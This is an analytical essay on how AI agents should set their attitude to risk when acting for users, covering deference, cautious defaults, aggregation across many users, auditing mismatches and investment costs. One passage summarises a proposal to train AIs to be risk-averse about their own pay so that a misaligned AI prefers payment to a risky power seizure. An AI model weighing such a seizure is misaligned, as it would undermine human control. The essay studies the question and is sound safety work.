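A designer who wants the agent to defer to the user's risk attitude can still pick the wrong attitude. Engineers have often assumed that an autonomous car should learn its user's driving style. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang et al., 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode in a simulated autonomous car and rated four driving styles: a defensive one, an aggressive one, another participant's and their own. They did not know that one of the styles was theirs, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out the jitter in the recordings to keep them from recognising it.

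The researchers measured how defensively each car drove, using measures such as its distance from other cars and its speed at junctions. On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. On each of four driving tasks, 80–93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46–67% failed to identify their own. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs, which correlated at only 0.40 with that of their real style.

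The preference for defensive driving was statistically significant on only two of the four tasks. On a task that involved changing lanes and merging back, many participants had driven very defensively themselves, and on average they preferred bolder driving. One of them, watching a replay of their own driving, said the car left more room than they would have.

This is a small study, and the simulator had no motion and no real danger. Participants also chose from only four styles, which may not have included the one they would have liked best. People may prefer gentle driving for comfort, or because a passenger can't brake, as much as because of their attitude to risk. However, in a survey of 352 people, most also said they wanted a self-driving car to drive as they do, but less aggressively.

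Basu and colleagues conclude that users can easily demonstrate how they drive but perhaps not how they want a car to drive for them. The same may be true of other decisions, and the difference could be toward more risk, as with the investor who wants a bolder adviser. An agent that asks the user about a gamble should therefore say who is choosing. "Which option should I take for you?" may get a different answer from "Which option would you take?", and an agent that defers to the user needs the answer to the first.

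### Representatives and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose two models for AI agents. A proxy agent represents its user and should copy their risk attitude. Users control it by adjusting it to match themselves, and they can predict what it will do if they know themselves well. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to produce good results, so its developers set its risk attitude or allow only a narrow range. Users control it by choosing among versions with different attitudes, and they need its track record to predict what it will do.

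An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in the user's name is a clear example of a proxy. Other people will treat its messages as the user's own, so if a cautious user's assistant threatens to walk away from a negotiation, the other side will draw conclusions about the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that users can share responsibility for what an assistant does only if they can recognise its actions as theirs, which is difficult when the assistant takes far more risk than they would.

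But an agent may have to defer even if it does not represent anyone. Clatterbuck and colleagues count lawyers and personal assistants as representatives, but not doctors or travel agents. Makins's arguments depend on the patient's autonomy and well-being, not on who speaks for the patient, so they still apply to doctors. Similarly, an agent that books a train for Ines doesn't speak for her, but she bears the risk of missing the party.

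Investing combines the two models. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a comparison by the brokerage firm Charles Schwab of how three portfolios would have performed between 1970 and 2014.

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Average yearly return | Largest loss | Final value of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | 8.1% | 14.0% | $389,519 |
| Moderate | 60% | 9.4% | 32.3% | $676,126 |
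| Aggressive | 80% | 10.0% | 44.4% | $892,028 |

Experts designed the portfolios, and none consists entirely of stocks or entirely of bonds. The client chooses one, so their attitude still determines how much risk they take within that range. The choice can also reveal a conflict in that attitude. A client may be unable to bear a large loss in any one year and also fear having too little in retirement. The conservative portfolio protects them from the large loss but would have left them with less than half as much as the aggressive one. Telling the adviser to defer to the client doesn't help until the client decides which risk matters more.

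Investment law requires advisers to consider the client's attitude to risk. Article 25 of the European Union's 2014 directive on markets in financial instruments (MiFID II) requires a firm that gives investment advice or manages a client's portfolio to ask about the client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses, and to make recommendations that suit both. A client who is willing to risk next month's rent has a high risk tolerance but little ability to bear losses, so the adviser cannot follow the client's attitude alone. An accompanying regulation makes the firm just as responsible for this assessment when an automated system carries it out.

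Driving is closer to the tool model, because other people on the road share the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues think it would be unacceptable for a car to copy a user who drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit or cuts across lanes of traffic. The car can still follow the passenger's wishes when choosing among safe ways of driving. The results of Basu and colleagues suggest starting with a somewhat more defensive style than the user's own, then letting passengers ask for a different one. Preferences varied with the task, so someone who wants a wide gap on the motorway may still want the car to turn more briskly in town.

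## What should the default be when attitudes are unknown or one design serves many users?

An agent cannot defer to a user's risk attitude when that attitude is unknown. The only information it has about a new user may be their first request, and a developer who gives the same design to thousands of people cannot match it to each person's attitude. The agent must still choose between the sure 40 and the 50% chance of 100, so it needs a default.

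### Assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak proposed that someone choosing for another person should use that person's risk attitude if they know it, and otherwise assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". "Within reason" excludes some attitudes even though they are consistent. For example, a person could coherently prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, but nobody has to plan for that possibility.

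Mogensen explains that the most risk aversion Buchak considers reasonable is roughly caring five times as much about the worse half of the results as about the better half. In an even gamble, the better result then gets a weight of r(0.5) = 1/6. With linear utility, a 50% chance of 100 is worth 100/6, or about 16.7.

An agent that follows this rule takes the sure 40, and it would also take a sure 20. Kate would turn down the 20, because her certainty equivalent for the gamble is 30. The default is therefore more cautious than Kate, who is already quite cautious. Buchak's aim is a choice that nobody it affects could reasonably reject as too risky, rather than one that matches the typical user. In one of Buchak's examples, the driver of a carpool finds that the seat belts in the back are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without repairing the belts, but doesn't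 need permission to make the repair and arrive late, even if all of them would rather have skipped it.

Clatterbuck and colleagues question whether too much caution is always a smaller mistake than too little. They compare choosing a default to choosing between two tuberculosis tests, one of which raises more false alarms while the other misses more cases. Choosing a test requires deciding which error is worse. If an agent is too cautious with a bold client's savings, the client loses a chance of higher returns and has grounds to complain. A designer who treats exposure to losses as much worse than missing out on gains is already being strongly risk-averse.

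This is a good objection, and the seat belt example makes it easy to miss because it compares a serious injury with a short delay. In the choice between 40 and the gamble, it isn't clear what counts as a loss. Gambling puts the 40 at risk if the user already owns it, but if they start with nothing, gambling can only leave them where they are or make them better off.

A developer also cannot assume that people are generally more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves. French general practitioners were, but *Antisocial motives explain increased risk aversion for others in decisions from experience* describes the wider evidence as mixed. Some experiments found more caution, which researchers often attribute to a sense of responsibility. Other experiments found less, which is sometimes attributed to people following a social norm in favor of risk-taking more closely when they choose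 for someone else.

A cautious default also assumes that the safe option is worth having. In *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, Hecht argues that one may sometimes choose a riskier option for another person even if it doesn't maximise their expected utility. The difficulty is finding a justification that the person could accept however the gamble turns out. Hecht thinks this is easier when the person is in a vulnerable situation and all their options are bad.

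Suppose a patient will live for one more year with ordinary care, while an operation offers a 10% chance of nine more years and a 90% chance of immediate death. If every year counts equally, the operation is worth 0.9 years on average, so a risk-neutral agent and one that follows Buchak's default would both reject it. A doctor who chose it could still tell the family afterwards that the patient had very little to lose. This is a narrow exception, though. If the patient sees a single year as almost worthless, their utilities already favour the operation and the doctor doesn't need an exception. And a user who can have 40 for certain is not in such a desperate position.

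Buchak's rule also plays a part in a theory of fair distribution. In the "original position", which John Harsanyi and John Rawls made famous, people choose how a society should share its goods without knowing who in it they will be. Buchak combines this idea with a principle about taking risks to argue that the interests of worse-off people matter more. Under the 1/6 limit, a society where half the people have 100 and half have nothing is only as good as one where everyone has 16.7. Buchak (2026) argued in a conference talk that choosing a risk for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people, whether or not the chooser knows that person's attitude to risk.

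If this is right, a developer who picks a default for users whose risk attitudes are unknown is taking a position on fairness as well as risk. But half the people in the divided society are certain to end up with nothing, whereas a user who gambles may well end up with 100. So a developer could give priority to the worse-off and still think that 5 to 1 is too cautious for a single user's gamble.

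### Averaging, regret and asking

An agent that has some idea which attitudes are common can average each option's expected utility over those attitudes instead of planning for the most cautious one. Suppose a new traveller is equally likely to be like Ines, for whom the slow train has a utility of 0.8, or like Omar, for whom it has a utility of 0.3. The fast train has an expected utility of 0.5 for both. The average is then 0.55 for the slow train and 0.5 for the fast one.

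In a 2003 paper on "expected expected utility", Craig Boutilier pointed out that this rule's decisions depend on the scale the designer chooses for each utility function. If we multiply all of Omar's utilities by 3, his own choices stay the same, but the average now favours the fast train.

| Option | Ines | Omar | Average | Omar × 3 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow train | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
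| Fast train | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The designer therefore needs a common scale. Giving every candidate's best outcome a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0, as the first three columns of numbers do, assumes that the difference between the two matters equally to everyone. The result can also depend on outcomes that neither train leads to. Suppose the designer adds "stranded overnight" as the new worst outcome. Ines dreads this so much that arriving after the party now has a utility of 0.9 for her, but only 0.1 for Omar. On the new scale, the slow train is worth 0.98 to Ines and 0.37 to Omar, and the fast train is worth 0.95 and 0.55. The average now favours the fast train (0.75 against 0.675), although neither traveller has changed their mind about the trains.

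Users' losses can also be compared in money. Suppose the agent must choose between a sure 40 and a gamble, and the user is equally likely to be like Kate, who values the gamble at 30, or like Lena, who values it at 45. Kate loses the equivalent of 10 if the agent gambles, and Lena loses the equivalent of 5 if it takes the 40. The sure 40 is therefore the better default, provided that a given amount of money matters equally to both.

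If the agent has no idea how likely each attitude is, it can minimise the largest possible regret, a rule that goes back to Leonard Savage. An option's regret is how much worse it is for the user than the option that suits them best. Suppose the gamble's certainty equivalent could be anywhere from Buchak's 16.7 to the risk-neutral 50. The regret could be as high as 23.3 for gambling but only 10 for taking the 40, so the agent takes the 40. With this range, it would take any sure amount above 33.3, whereas under Buchak's rule it would take any above 16.7.

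The agent no longer plans only for the most cautious user, but its choice now depends on the boldest user the designer allows for. If the certainty equivalent could be as high as 70, taking the 40 could mean a regret of 30, and the agent would gamble. Regret must also be comparable across users. If the agent measures it in utilities for Ines and Omar, the slow train's largest regret is smaller (0.2 against 0.3), but tripling Omar's utilities raises the 0.2 to 0.6 and reverses the choice.

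Asking the user avoids most of these problems, but it only helps when the answer could change the agent's choice. Kate and Lena would both want the gamble if the sure amount were 25, and both would want the sure amount if it were 60. At 40 they disagree, and an agent that takes the 40 without asking loses 5 for Lena and nothing for Kate, an average of 2.5. Asking is then worthwhile if it bothers the user less than losing 2.5 would.

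After a decision turns out badly, the agent could also tell the user how likely that result was and ask whether they still want it to make decisions like that one, as Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest.

Users also need time to answer. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian. The car alerted the test driver 0.2 seconds before the impact, according to a report cited by Clatterbuck and colleagues. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn developers not to shift legal liability to users by asking for approval at the last second, because a person who cannot examine a plan has not really endorsed it.

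When only the user bears the result and the agent cannot ask, a moderately cautious default seems better than the most cautious one that is still reasonable. It fits what most people choose in experiments, and it doesn't make Kate settle for 20.

### One choice or a hundred

Thoma argues that artificial agents cannot yet bear moral responsibility, so they act as "moral proxies" for people, and it is often unclear for whom. An agent may stand in for the person who would otherwise have faced the decision, such as a car's owner, or for someone who controls many agents at once, such as a designer or a regulator. Car owners face dangerous situations one at a time, if at all, while designers in effect decide thousands of them together.

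This changes what the rescue centre in Thoma's example should do. In a single emergency, a coordinator can reasonably save one person for certain instead of taking a 50% chance of saving three. But if a designer must set one rule for a hundred independent emergencies, the cautious rule saves 100 people, while the risky rule saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma thinks the cautious rule is unreasonable on this scale. A designer who decides for all the emergencies together should therefore make the centre risk-neutral in each one.

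Thoma makes the same argument about a self-driving car approaching a stumbling pedestrian. The car has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian if it stays in its lane, and a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car if it changes lanes. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out two deaths. But over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is only about 0.7%.

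The smaller the risky option's average advantage, the more cases this argument requires. If the risky option has a 34% chance of saving three people, the risky rule saves an average of 102 people in a hundred emergencies, but it has about a 46% chance of saving fewer than the 100 that the cautious rule saves. It would take more than 33,000 emergencies to bring the chance of doing worse than the cautious rule below 0.5%. So when the two options are this close, a designer with a few hundred cases can't justify risk neutrality by saying it will almost certainly do better.

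Even with enough cases, the conclusion depends partly on judgment. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, points out that an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (exponential utility) rejects a whole series of independent gambles if it rejects each one. Such a planner would be consistent, so Thoma has to argue that its caution is unreasonable. That is easy when the cautious rule leads to about 50 more deaths in every hundred emergencies.

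### Shared failures and single lives

Thoma's figures assume that the emergencies are independent. Suppose instead that the rescue method is new and equally likely to work 80% or 20% of the time. The chance of success in any one emergency is still 50%. But if the method works only 20% of the time, the risky rule saves only about 60 people in a hundred emergencies. The chance that it does worse than the cautious rule is now about 50%, and adding more emergencies does not reduce it.

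Copies of one AI system are especially likely to fail together because they run the same software and may make the same mistaken estimates. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention the sudden crashes in financial markets caused by automated systems that are fast, numerous and often correlated. Users can also lose together when the agents make no mistake. If a hundred users take the same fast train from Karlsruhe and it runs late, they all miss the connection at Mannheim. The developer should therefore count the hundred trips as a single gamble.

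Another reply is that each user faces only one case. If a developer lets an agent gamble for 1,000 people like Kate, the people together receive about 50,000 instead of 40,000, but about 500 of them get nothing. Thoma accepts that a developer's rule doesn't change the odds or outcomes any one person faces, and that a risk-averse user would not endorse the rule.

This reply works for Kate but not for the rescue centre. Before an emergency, nobody knows which of the four victims they would be. The cautious rule saves one of the four, so it gives a victim a 1/4 chance of rescue. The risky rule gives a 3/8 chance, because a victim has a 3/4 chance of being at the larger accident and a 1/2 chance of being rescued there. The only possible results for each person are rescue and no rescue, so everyone who wants to be rescued has reason to prefer the risky rule, whatever their attitude to risk. The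 coordinator may be averse to risk in the number of lives saved, but the people who might need rescuing have no reason to share that aversion.

No such argument persuades Kate to gamble, because her own chances stay the same however many other people gamble. If a hundred users agreed to gamble separately and share the winnings equally, each would almost certainly end up with at least 40, and Kate would probably accept. But users can share money in this way, and they cannot share a missed party or a lost year of life.

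The argument from large numbers also applies to a single user who faces many small gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that many people who would refuse one coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750 would accept a hundred of them. If agents let people make far more such decisions, more users may want their agents to be close to risk-neutral in each one. The agent would have to tell the user that it is judging the series as a whole, and make sure that the user could afford a run of losses.

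Thoma sees problems whether agents stand in for individual users or for designers and regulators. If they stand in for users, they should come with adjustable risk settings, or at least a default that suits the users. This keeps companies from imposing one view of risk on people who reasonably disagree, but the total result may be almost certain to be worse. If agents stand in for designers or regulators, those groups gain control over decisions that individuals used to make for themselves. Users may also feel responsible for a choice they would never have endorsed. Thoma thinks this makes it harder to say that designers and users share responsibility, since each may have to answer for a decision that makes sense only from the other's position.

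### When every user disagrees with the total

Suppose the agent decides for Kate and for another user who also values the gamble at 30. It can take 40 for each of them, or bet on a single coin flip that gives 100 to one user on heads and 100 to the other on tails. A planner that considers only the total chooses the bet, because it guarantees 100 rather than 80, even though both users would rather have the 40.

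Mogensen, building on work by Jacob Nebel and Simon Blessenohl, gives an example that rules out one explanation for this, that the planner should care about equality because the bet always leaves one user with nothing. Two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, have the same wealth, utility function and risk function, and both make the usual Allais choices. One ticket drawn from 100 determines how many millions of dollars each receives.

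| Gamble | Person | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Afryea | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| E | Beom-seok | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | Afryea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | Beom-seok | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Both prefer F, which gives Afryea the sure million and Beom-seok the chance of five million. But on every ticket, E and F pay the same two amounts and differ at most in who gets which, so the total and the degree of inequality are the same. Anyone who judges the options only by how good their outcomes are should therefore be indifferent between them.

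Mogensen concludes that deference to people's risk attitudes needs a basis other than the goodness of outcomes, such as respect for each person's authority over their own affairs. A planner favours F if it works out what each person's prospects are worth to them and then combines those values, but not if it adds up everyone's results first and then applies a risk function to the total.

For groups, Richard Pettigrew recommends the first method, with a risk function that is a weighted average of the members' risk functions and gives more weight to cautious members. For example, if Kate's r(0.5) is 0.3 and a risk-neutral user's is 0.5, giving Kate a weight of 3/4 and the other user 1/4 makes the group's r(0.5) 0.35. The group then values a shared 50% chance of 100 at 35, so it takes the sure 40. Afryea and Beom-seok have the same risk function, so their group uses it and ranks E and F equally.

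Pettigrew accepts that this method can go against what everyone wants. The same can happen without any aversion to risk, if people agree on an option only because they disagree about the probabilities. In a later reply to Mogensen, Pettigrew argues that a planner must justify its risk function to the people it affects, but not every choice that follows from that function. Mogensen is unconvinced. If the planner chose E, it could tell both people that no option scores higher on their own risk function. But E and F tie on every risk function, so giving this answer shows no regard for their particular attitudes.

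Mogensen's argument is the better one if a developer has promised to respect users' attitudes. A company that monitored only total payouts, or even the full spread of payouts across its users, would find no difference between E and F, although every user preferred F. To detect that preference, it would have to evaluate each user's prospects separately. If users wanted different things, it would also need a common scale to combine those evaluations, as the average over Ines and Omar did.

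The cautious default is harder to defend for very large groups. Buchak applies it to decisions that mainly affect future people, whose attitudes nobody can know, and uses it to support precautionary climate policy. Pettigrew argues that someone who accepts this default and wants to maximise total welfare may have to favour the voluntary extinction of humanity, because survival carries some risk of a terrible future. Mogensen replies that respecting people's attitudes means considering each person's own prospects, which are undefined for someone who may never exist. An agent with existing users doesn't have that problem, but Pettigrew's example shows that giving the worst case several times its normal weight can lead to extreme results.

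### What developers can offer

Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven ways to divide control over an agent's risk attitude, from full control by the user to full control by the developer.

| Option | Where the agent's attitude comes from | What it could mean for Kate, who wants the sure 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure deference | The user | The agent takes the 40 |
| Deference with guardrails | The user, within limits | It takes the 40 if her attitude is within the limits |
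| Partly adjustable default | The developer, with some movement towards the user | It gambles if it starts at a certainty equivalent of 50 and moves only to 45 |
| Demographic default | People similar to the user | It gambles if they typically value the gamble at 45 |
| Menu of fixed attitudes | The user picks one of several agents | It takes the 40 if she picks a cautious one |
| Fixed attitude for each domain | The developer, according to the stakes and the kind of decision | It may gamble on dinner but not with her savings |
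| One fixed attitude | The developer | It gambles if the setting is risk-neutral |

A menu of agents works well for new users because their choice tells the developer something about their attitude to risk. It also lets users take some responsibility for the risk, but only if they understand what they are choosing. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a company offering several travel assistants should publish how many flights each one's users miss, how long they wait in airports and how much they spend. They point to American rules for workplace retirement plans. For funds without a fixed return, savers must receive the returns over one, five and ten years, alongside those of a market index, in a format that makes the funds easy to compare.

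Guardrails address the separate problem that a user's known attitude may be unreasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of an investment assistant that puts everything into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies. A developer could be reckless for offering the assistant despite knowing the danger, or negligent for never testing it. Clatterbuck and colleagues don't propose a general limit, because what counts as reckless depends on the stakes and setting.

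Limits on boldness are easier to justify than limits on caution, because a very bold agent can ruin its user or injure other people, while an extremely cautious one usually makes its user miss some gains. If users understand this and still want the caution, a developer has little reason to overrule them. A warning about the gains they are likely to miss would be enough in most cases.

Even pure deference isn't neutral between users, because one user's agent can affect other users. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that if many agents enter a market and take much more risk than most people would, they may drive up prices and force others to take more risk than they want. They compare this to Chicago, where traffic sometimes moves 20 miles per hour above the speed limit and careful drivers have to speed to keep up. But giving every agent the same attitude brings back the danger that they all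 fail together.

An agent could combine these options by taking its risk attitude from the user for decisions that affect only the user, starting from a moderately cautious default, and asking when the choice is close. For risks that fall on other people, the developer or a regulator should set the rule. Thoma's argument for risk neutrality is strongest when there are many such cases and they are largely independent.

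### The agent's attitude to its own resources

*Risk-Averse AIs* uses the same example, in which an AI would choose $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing, but here the money belongs to the AI. The paper proposes that companies pay AI systems for their work and train them to be risk-averse about the resources they control. An AI with harmful goals would then prefer a small, fairly reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize power. With exponential utility and a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, it would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe.

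Nobody would want an agent to manage their savings this way, and *Risk-Averse AIs* doesn't suggest it. The paper calls constant absolute risk aversion "a bad model of human preferences but a good alignment target", and it separates the AI's risk attitude toward its own resources from the one it uses for a user's wealth. The payment scheme links the two. Hedge funds similarly design salaries and bonuses to encourage traders who are cautious with their own money to be nearly risk-neutral with the fund's money.

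How the company pays the AI affects which option it chooses. Suppose this AI earns one dollar for every dollar it makes for its user. It values an even chance of $100 at $38.0, so it takes the sure $40 for every user, including those who would rather gamble. To make it risk-neutral on the user's behalf, the company could pay it $69.3 when the user gets $100, $22.3 when the user gets $40 and nothing otherwise. These payments give the AI utilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, in proportion to the user's result. The AI then gambles, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.25 and the sure $40 gives it only 0.2. For a user with utility √x, the company would raise the middle payment to $38.0, which gives the sure $40 a utility of about 0.32, so the AI takes it.

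In theory, this separation works if the AI cares about its payments in the intended way, but training may not keep the two attitudes fully apart. *Risk-Averse AIs* notes that training in one domain can have surprising effects in others, and that training an AI to be risk-averse might make it generally timid or unambitious. An AI that has learned to take a sure $4 for itself over an even chance of $10 might do the same with its user's money. Developers could check for this by offering the AI identical gambles and changing only whose money is at stake.

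## How does a mismatch show up in the agent's choices, and what does it cost?

Suppose a user has exponential utility with β = 0.01, but their agent plans with β = 0.005. By the entropic formula, an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 38.0 to the user and 43.8 to the agent. Both would choose the gamble if the sure alternative were 30 and the sure amount if it were 50. They disagree only when the sure amount is between 38.0 and 43.8. At 40, for example, the agent gambles although the user would prefer the sure amount.

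The agent is only half as risk-averse as the user, but this is hard to notice. If the sure amounts were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the two would make the same choice about 94% of the time, and there is a 30% chance that they would agree on 20 such choices in a row. An auditor who knows the user's certainty equivalent can find the mismatch much faster by offering the agent sure amounts of 37 and 39. An agent that matches the user refuses the 37 and takes the 39. A bolder one refuses both, and a more cautious one takes both.

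When the agent wrongly gambles, the user loses the difference between the sure amount and the user's certainty equivalent of 38.0, which is at most 5.8. Averaged over all sure amounts from 0 to 100, the loss is only 0.17. But this average grows with the square of the gap between the user's and the agent's certainty equivalents, because a wider gap makes mistakes more frequent and larger.

The gap also depends on the size of the prize.

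| Even chance of | Worth to the user | Worth to the agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or nothing | 4.88 | 4.94 | 0.06 |
| 100 or nothing | 38.0 | 43.8 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 or nothing | 69.3 | 137.3 | 68.0 |

A user who tries out an agent on small purchases will therefore learn almost nothing about how it would handle their savings.

### Signs in longer tasks

A longer task contains many small decisions about risk, so a mismatch can show up as a repeated pattern. An agent that takes more risk than the user would tends to leave smaller safety margins and hedge less, and it may gather less information before it acts.

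Suppose catching a flight is worth 100 to the user and missing it is worth nothing. With no time to spare, the chance of missing it is 40%, and each extra quarter-hour halves that chance. If the user values avoiding each quarter-hour of waiting at 7, they would want to arrive 45 minutes early, with a 5% chance of missing the flight. The agent allows only 30 minutes, with a 10% chance, because the third quarter-hour is worth 7.6 under the user's β but only 6.2 under the agent's.

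The agent can also hedge. Suppose a plan has an even chance of yielding 100 or, if a connection fails, nothing. The agent could buy a ticket that refunds 20 if the connection fails. This refund is worth 14.2 to the user and 12.2 to the agent, so at a price of 13 the agent goes without it, though the user would buy it.

Finally, the agent could pay to find out whether the connection will hold before choosing between the gamble and the sure 40. This check is worth 25.6 under the user's risk attitude and 23.9 under the agent's. At a price of 25, the agent skips the check and gambles, which is worth 38.0 to the user. Buying the check would have been worth 40.6 to them.

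An over-cautious agent, by contrast, leaves too much margin and hedges too much, so it gets its user to the airport too early and pays for refunds they don't need. How much information an agent gathers is harder to interpret, because gathering too little can mean it is too bold or far too cautious. An agent with β = 0.05, for example, would pay at most 12.9 for the check, because it would be content to take the sure 40 anyway.

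We can't tell whether any of these habits reflects a mismatch without comparing it with the user's own values. For example, a thin margin is sensible if the user can easily take a later flight.

### What one odd choice can mean

Suppose an agent working for a user with utility √x books a fast train, worth 100 if the user makes a connection and nothing otherwise, instead of a slow train worth a sure 40. The user would have taken the slow train, since they value an even chance of 100 or nothing at 25. The agent may be risk-neutral and believe that the chance of making the connection is 50%, or it may have the user's utility function and believe that the chance is 65%. In the second case, the fast train has an expected utility of 0.65 × 10 = 6.5, compared with √40 ≈ 6.32 for the slow one. With this utility function, any belief above 63.2% leads to the same choice.

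The agent may also have misjudged what the user wants. If it thinks the last part of the party is worth only 20 to them, the slow train has a utility of √20 ≈ 4.47, so the agent chooses the fast train even at a 50% chance.

An auditor can separate these explanations by changing one element at a time:

- **Fix the odds.** The auditor tells the agent that the chance is 50% and checks that it plans with this number.
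- **Take risk attitude out of the choice.** The agent chooses between the fast train and a lottery with a 60% chance of the same prize. With only two possible results, it picks the option it thinks is more likely to pay.
- **Take chance out of the choice.** The agent chooses between the last part of the party for certain and something else that the user scores at 30.

| Agent | Told that the chance is 50% | Fast train or 60% lottery | Last part of the party or a sure 30 |
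|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, believes 50% | Fast train | Lottery | Party |
| Utility √x, believes 65% | Slow train | Fast train | Party |
| Utility √x, believes 50%, scores the last part at 20 | Fast train | Lottery | The 30 |

Once the auditor knows the agent has the right odds and values, they can vary the sure amount to find the agent's certainty equivalent. They should also ask each question several times, in case the agent's answers are partly random.

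Each explanation for a mismatch needs a different repair, so the designer has to find the right one. Suppose the agent believes 65% when the true chance is 50%, and the designer responds by making it more cautious, with utility x^0.4 instead of √x. It now values the fast train at 34 and correctly takes the slow one. But when it is later offered a known 50% chance of 100, it values that chance at only 17.7, so it would accept a sure 20 instead, which the user would turn down. The designer should have corrected the agent's delay data. If the agent is right about the 65%, there is no mismatch to repair, because the user would also want the fast train if they knew what the agent knows.

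### When resources run low

A resource limit can also change how much risk an agent takes, even if its objective stays the same. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have a budget and maximise their expected total reward. Gains add to the budget, losses reduce it, and the task ends when it reaches zero.

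This rule has two opposing effects. The agent can't lose more than it has left, so it ignores any part of a loss beyond its budget, which makes it bolder. But if the budget runs out, the agent also loses everything it could have earned later, which makes it more cautious.

In one example, the agent repeatedly chooses between two coins. The silver coin always pays 1. The golden coin wins 10 or loses 10 with equal probability, so it pays nothing on average. Suppose the agent has a budget of 1 and one round left. It can win 10 but lose only 1, so it chooses the golden coin, which is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 to the agent. With three rounds left, the golden coin is still the better first choice, with an expected final budget of 6.875 against 6.5. With ten rounds left, the silver coin is better, because an early loss would cost the agent nine rounds of safe income.

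If someone else has to pay the remaining debt, the agent's choice hurts them. In the one-round game, a user who is liable for the full 10 gets an average of 0 from the golden coin instead of a sure 1. The user and the agent may both be risk-neutral and still disagree, because the agent doesn't count 9 of the 10 that the user could lose.

Another example is an AI assistant whose budget is its user's goodwill. The budget rises by 10 when the user is satisfied and by 1 when the user is neutral. It falls by 20 when the user is dissatisfied and by 100 when the user is very dissatisfied. If it reaches zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant chooses among three actions.

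| Action | Possible results | True average | Average the agent counts, with 10 left and one round to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

When the assistant has little goodwill and the conversation is nearly over, it gives the extreme answer, although the moderate one is better for the user on average. With the same goodwill and a long conversation ahead, it asks for more detail, which can't end the conversation. With plenty of goodwill, it gives the moderate answer. So an agent with few resources tends to be bold near the end of a task and cautious when much of the task remains, while one with ample resources chooses what is best on average.

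Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that a larger penalty for the worst result would not help, because an assistant with only 10 left treats a penalty of 1,000 like one of 100. Within their model, the designer has to reward a safe alternative, and this is only sure to work if that alternative shares no possible results with the risky action. Extra reward for a satisfied user would make both the moderate and the extreme answer more attractive, while extra reward for a neutral user favours only the request for more detail. The designer can therefore rule out the extreme answer only by making the assistant less helpful.

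If the designer can change the objective itself, it is simpler to make it count the user's full loss. The moderate answer then scores 7 and the extreme one 4.5. This change doesn't correct an agent that plans too few steps ahead. For example, an agent that plans only to the end of the month for a user who cares about the whole year may take risks near the end of every month.

The model has a single resource and an agent that knows all the probabilities, so it shows how such shifts can arise but not how common they are in deployed systems. In informal tests, three language models that reason before answering made the same switch between the two coins.

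An auditor can look for this effect by changing only the budget or the number of steps. A user with utility √x becomes bolder as they get richer, so if an agent becomes bolder as its money runs out near the end of a task, the budget or step limit is a more likely cause than that kind of risk attitude.

### What a mismatch costs an investor

The losses so far have been a few points on one decision. An investing agent applies its risk attitude to the user's whole portfolio every day, so its mistakes add up.

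In the portfolio theory that Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, trace to Jan Mossin, Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson, investors hold different shares of stocks because they differ in risk aversion. Suppose stocks earn on average m more per year than a safe asset, with variance v. Let R be the investor's coefficient of relative risk aversion. If they put a share w of their money into stocks, the certainty equivalent of their yearly return, over and above the safe return, is

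C(w) = wm − ½Rvw².

The first term is the average gain from holding stocks, and the second is the cost of the risk. The formula is exact if stock prices follow the standard random walk and the investor keeps w constant by continually rebalancing. It is also the mean-variance objective with c = R/2. Each further unit of w adds m − Rvw, which falls to zero at the same best share as in the robo-adviser example:

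w = m / (Rv).

Suppose stocks earn 5% more than the safe asset and have a volatility of 20%, so that v = 0.2² = 0.04. A user with R = 5 wants 0.05 / (5 × 0.04) = 25% in stocks. An agent that plans with R = 2 puts 62.5% there.

| | User's R is 5, agent's is 2 | User's R is 2, agent's is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share in stocks the user wants | 25% | 62.5% |
| Share the agent chooses | 62.5% | 25% |
| Average gain over the safe asset, user's share | 1.25% | 3.13% |
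| Average gain over the safe asset, agent's share | 3.13% | 1.25% |
| Certainty equivalent, user's share | 0.63% | 1.56% |
| Certainty equivalent, agent's share | −0.78% | 1.00% |
| Yearly loss to the user | 1.41% | 0.56% |

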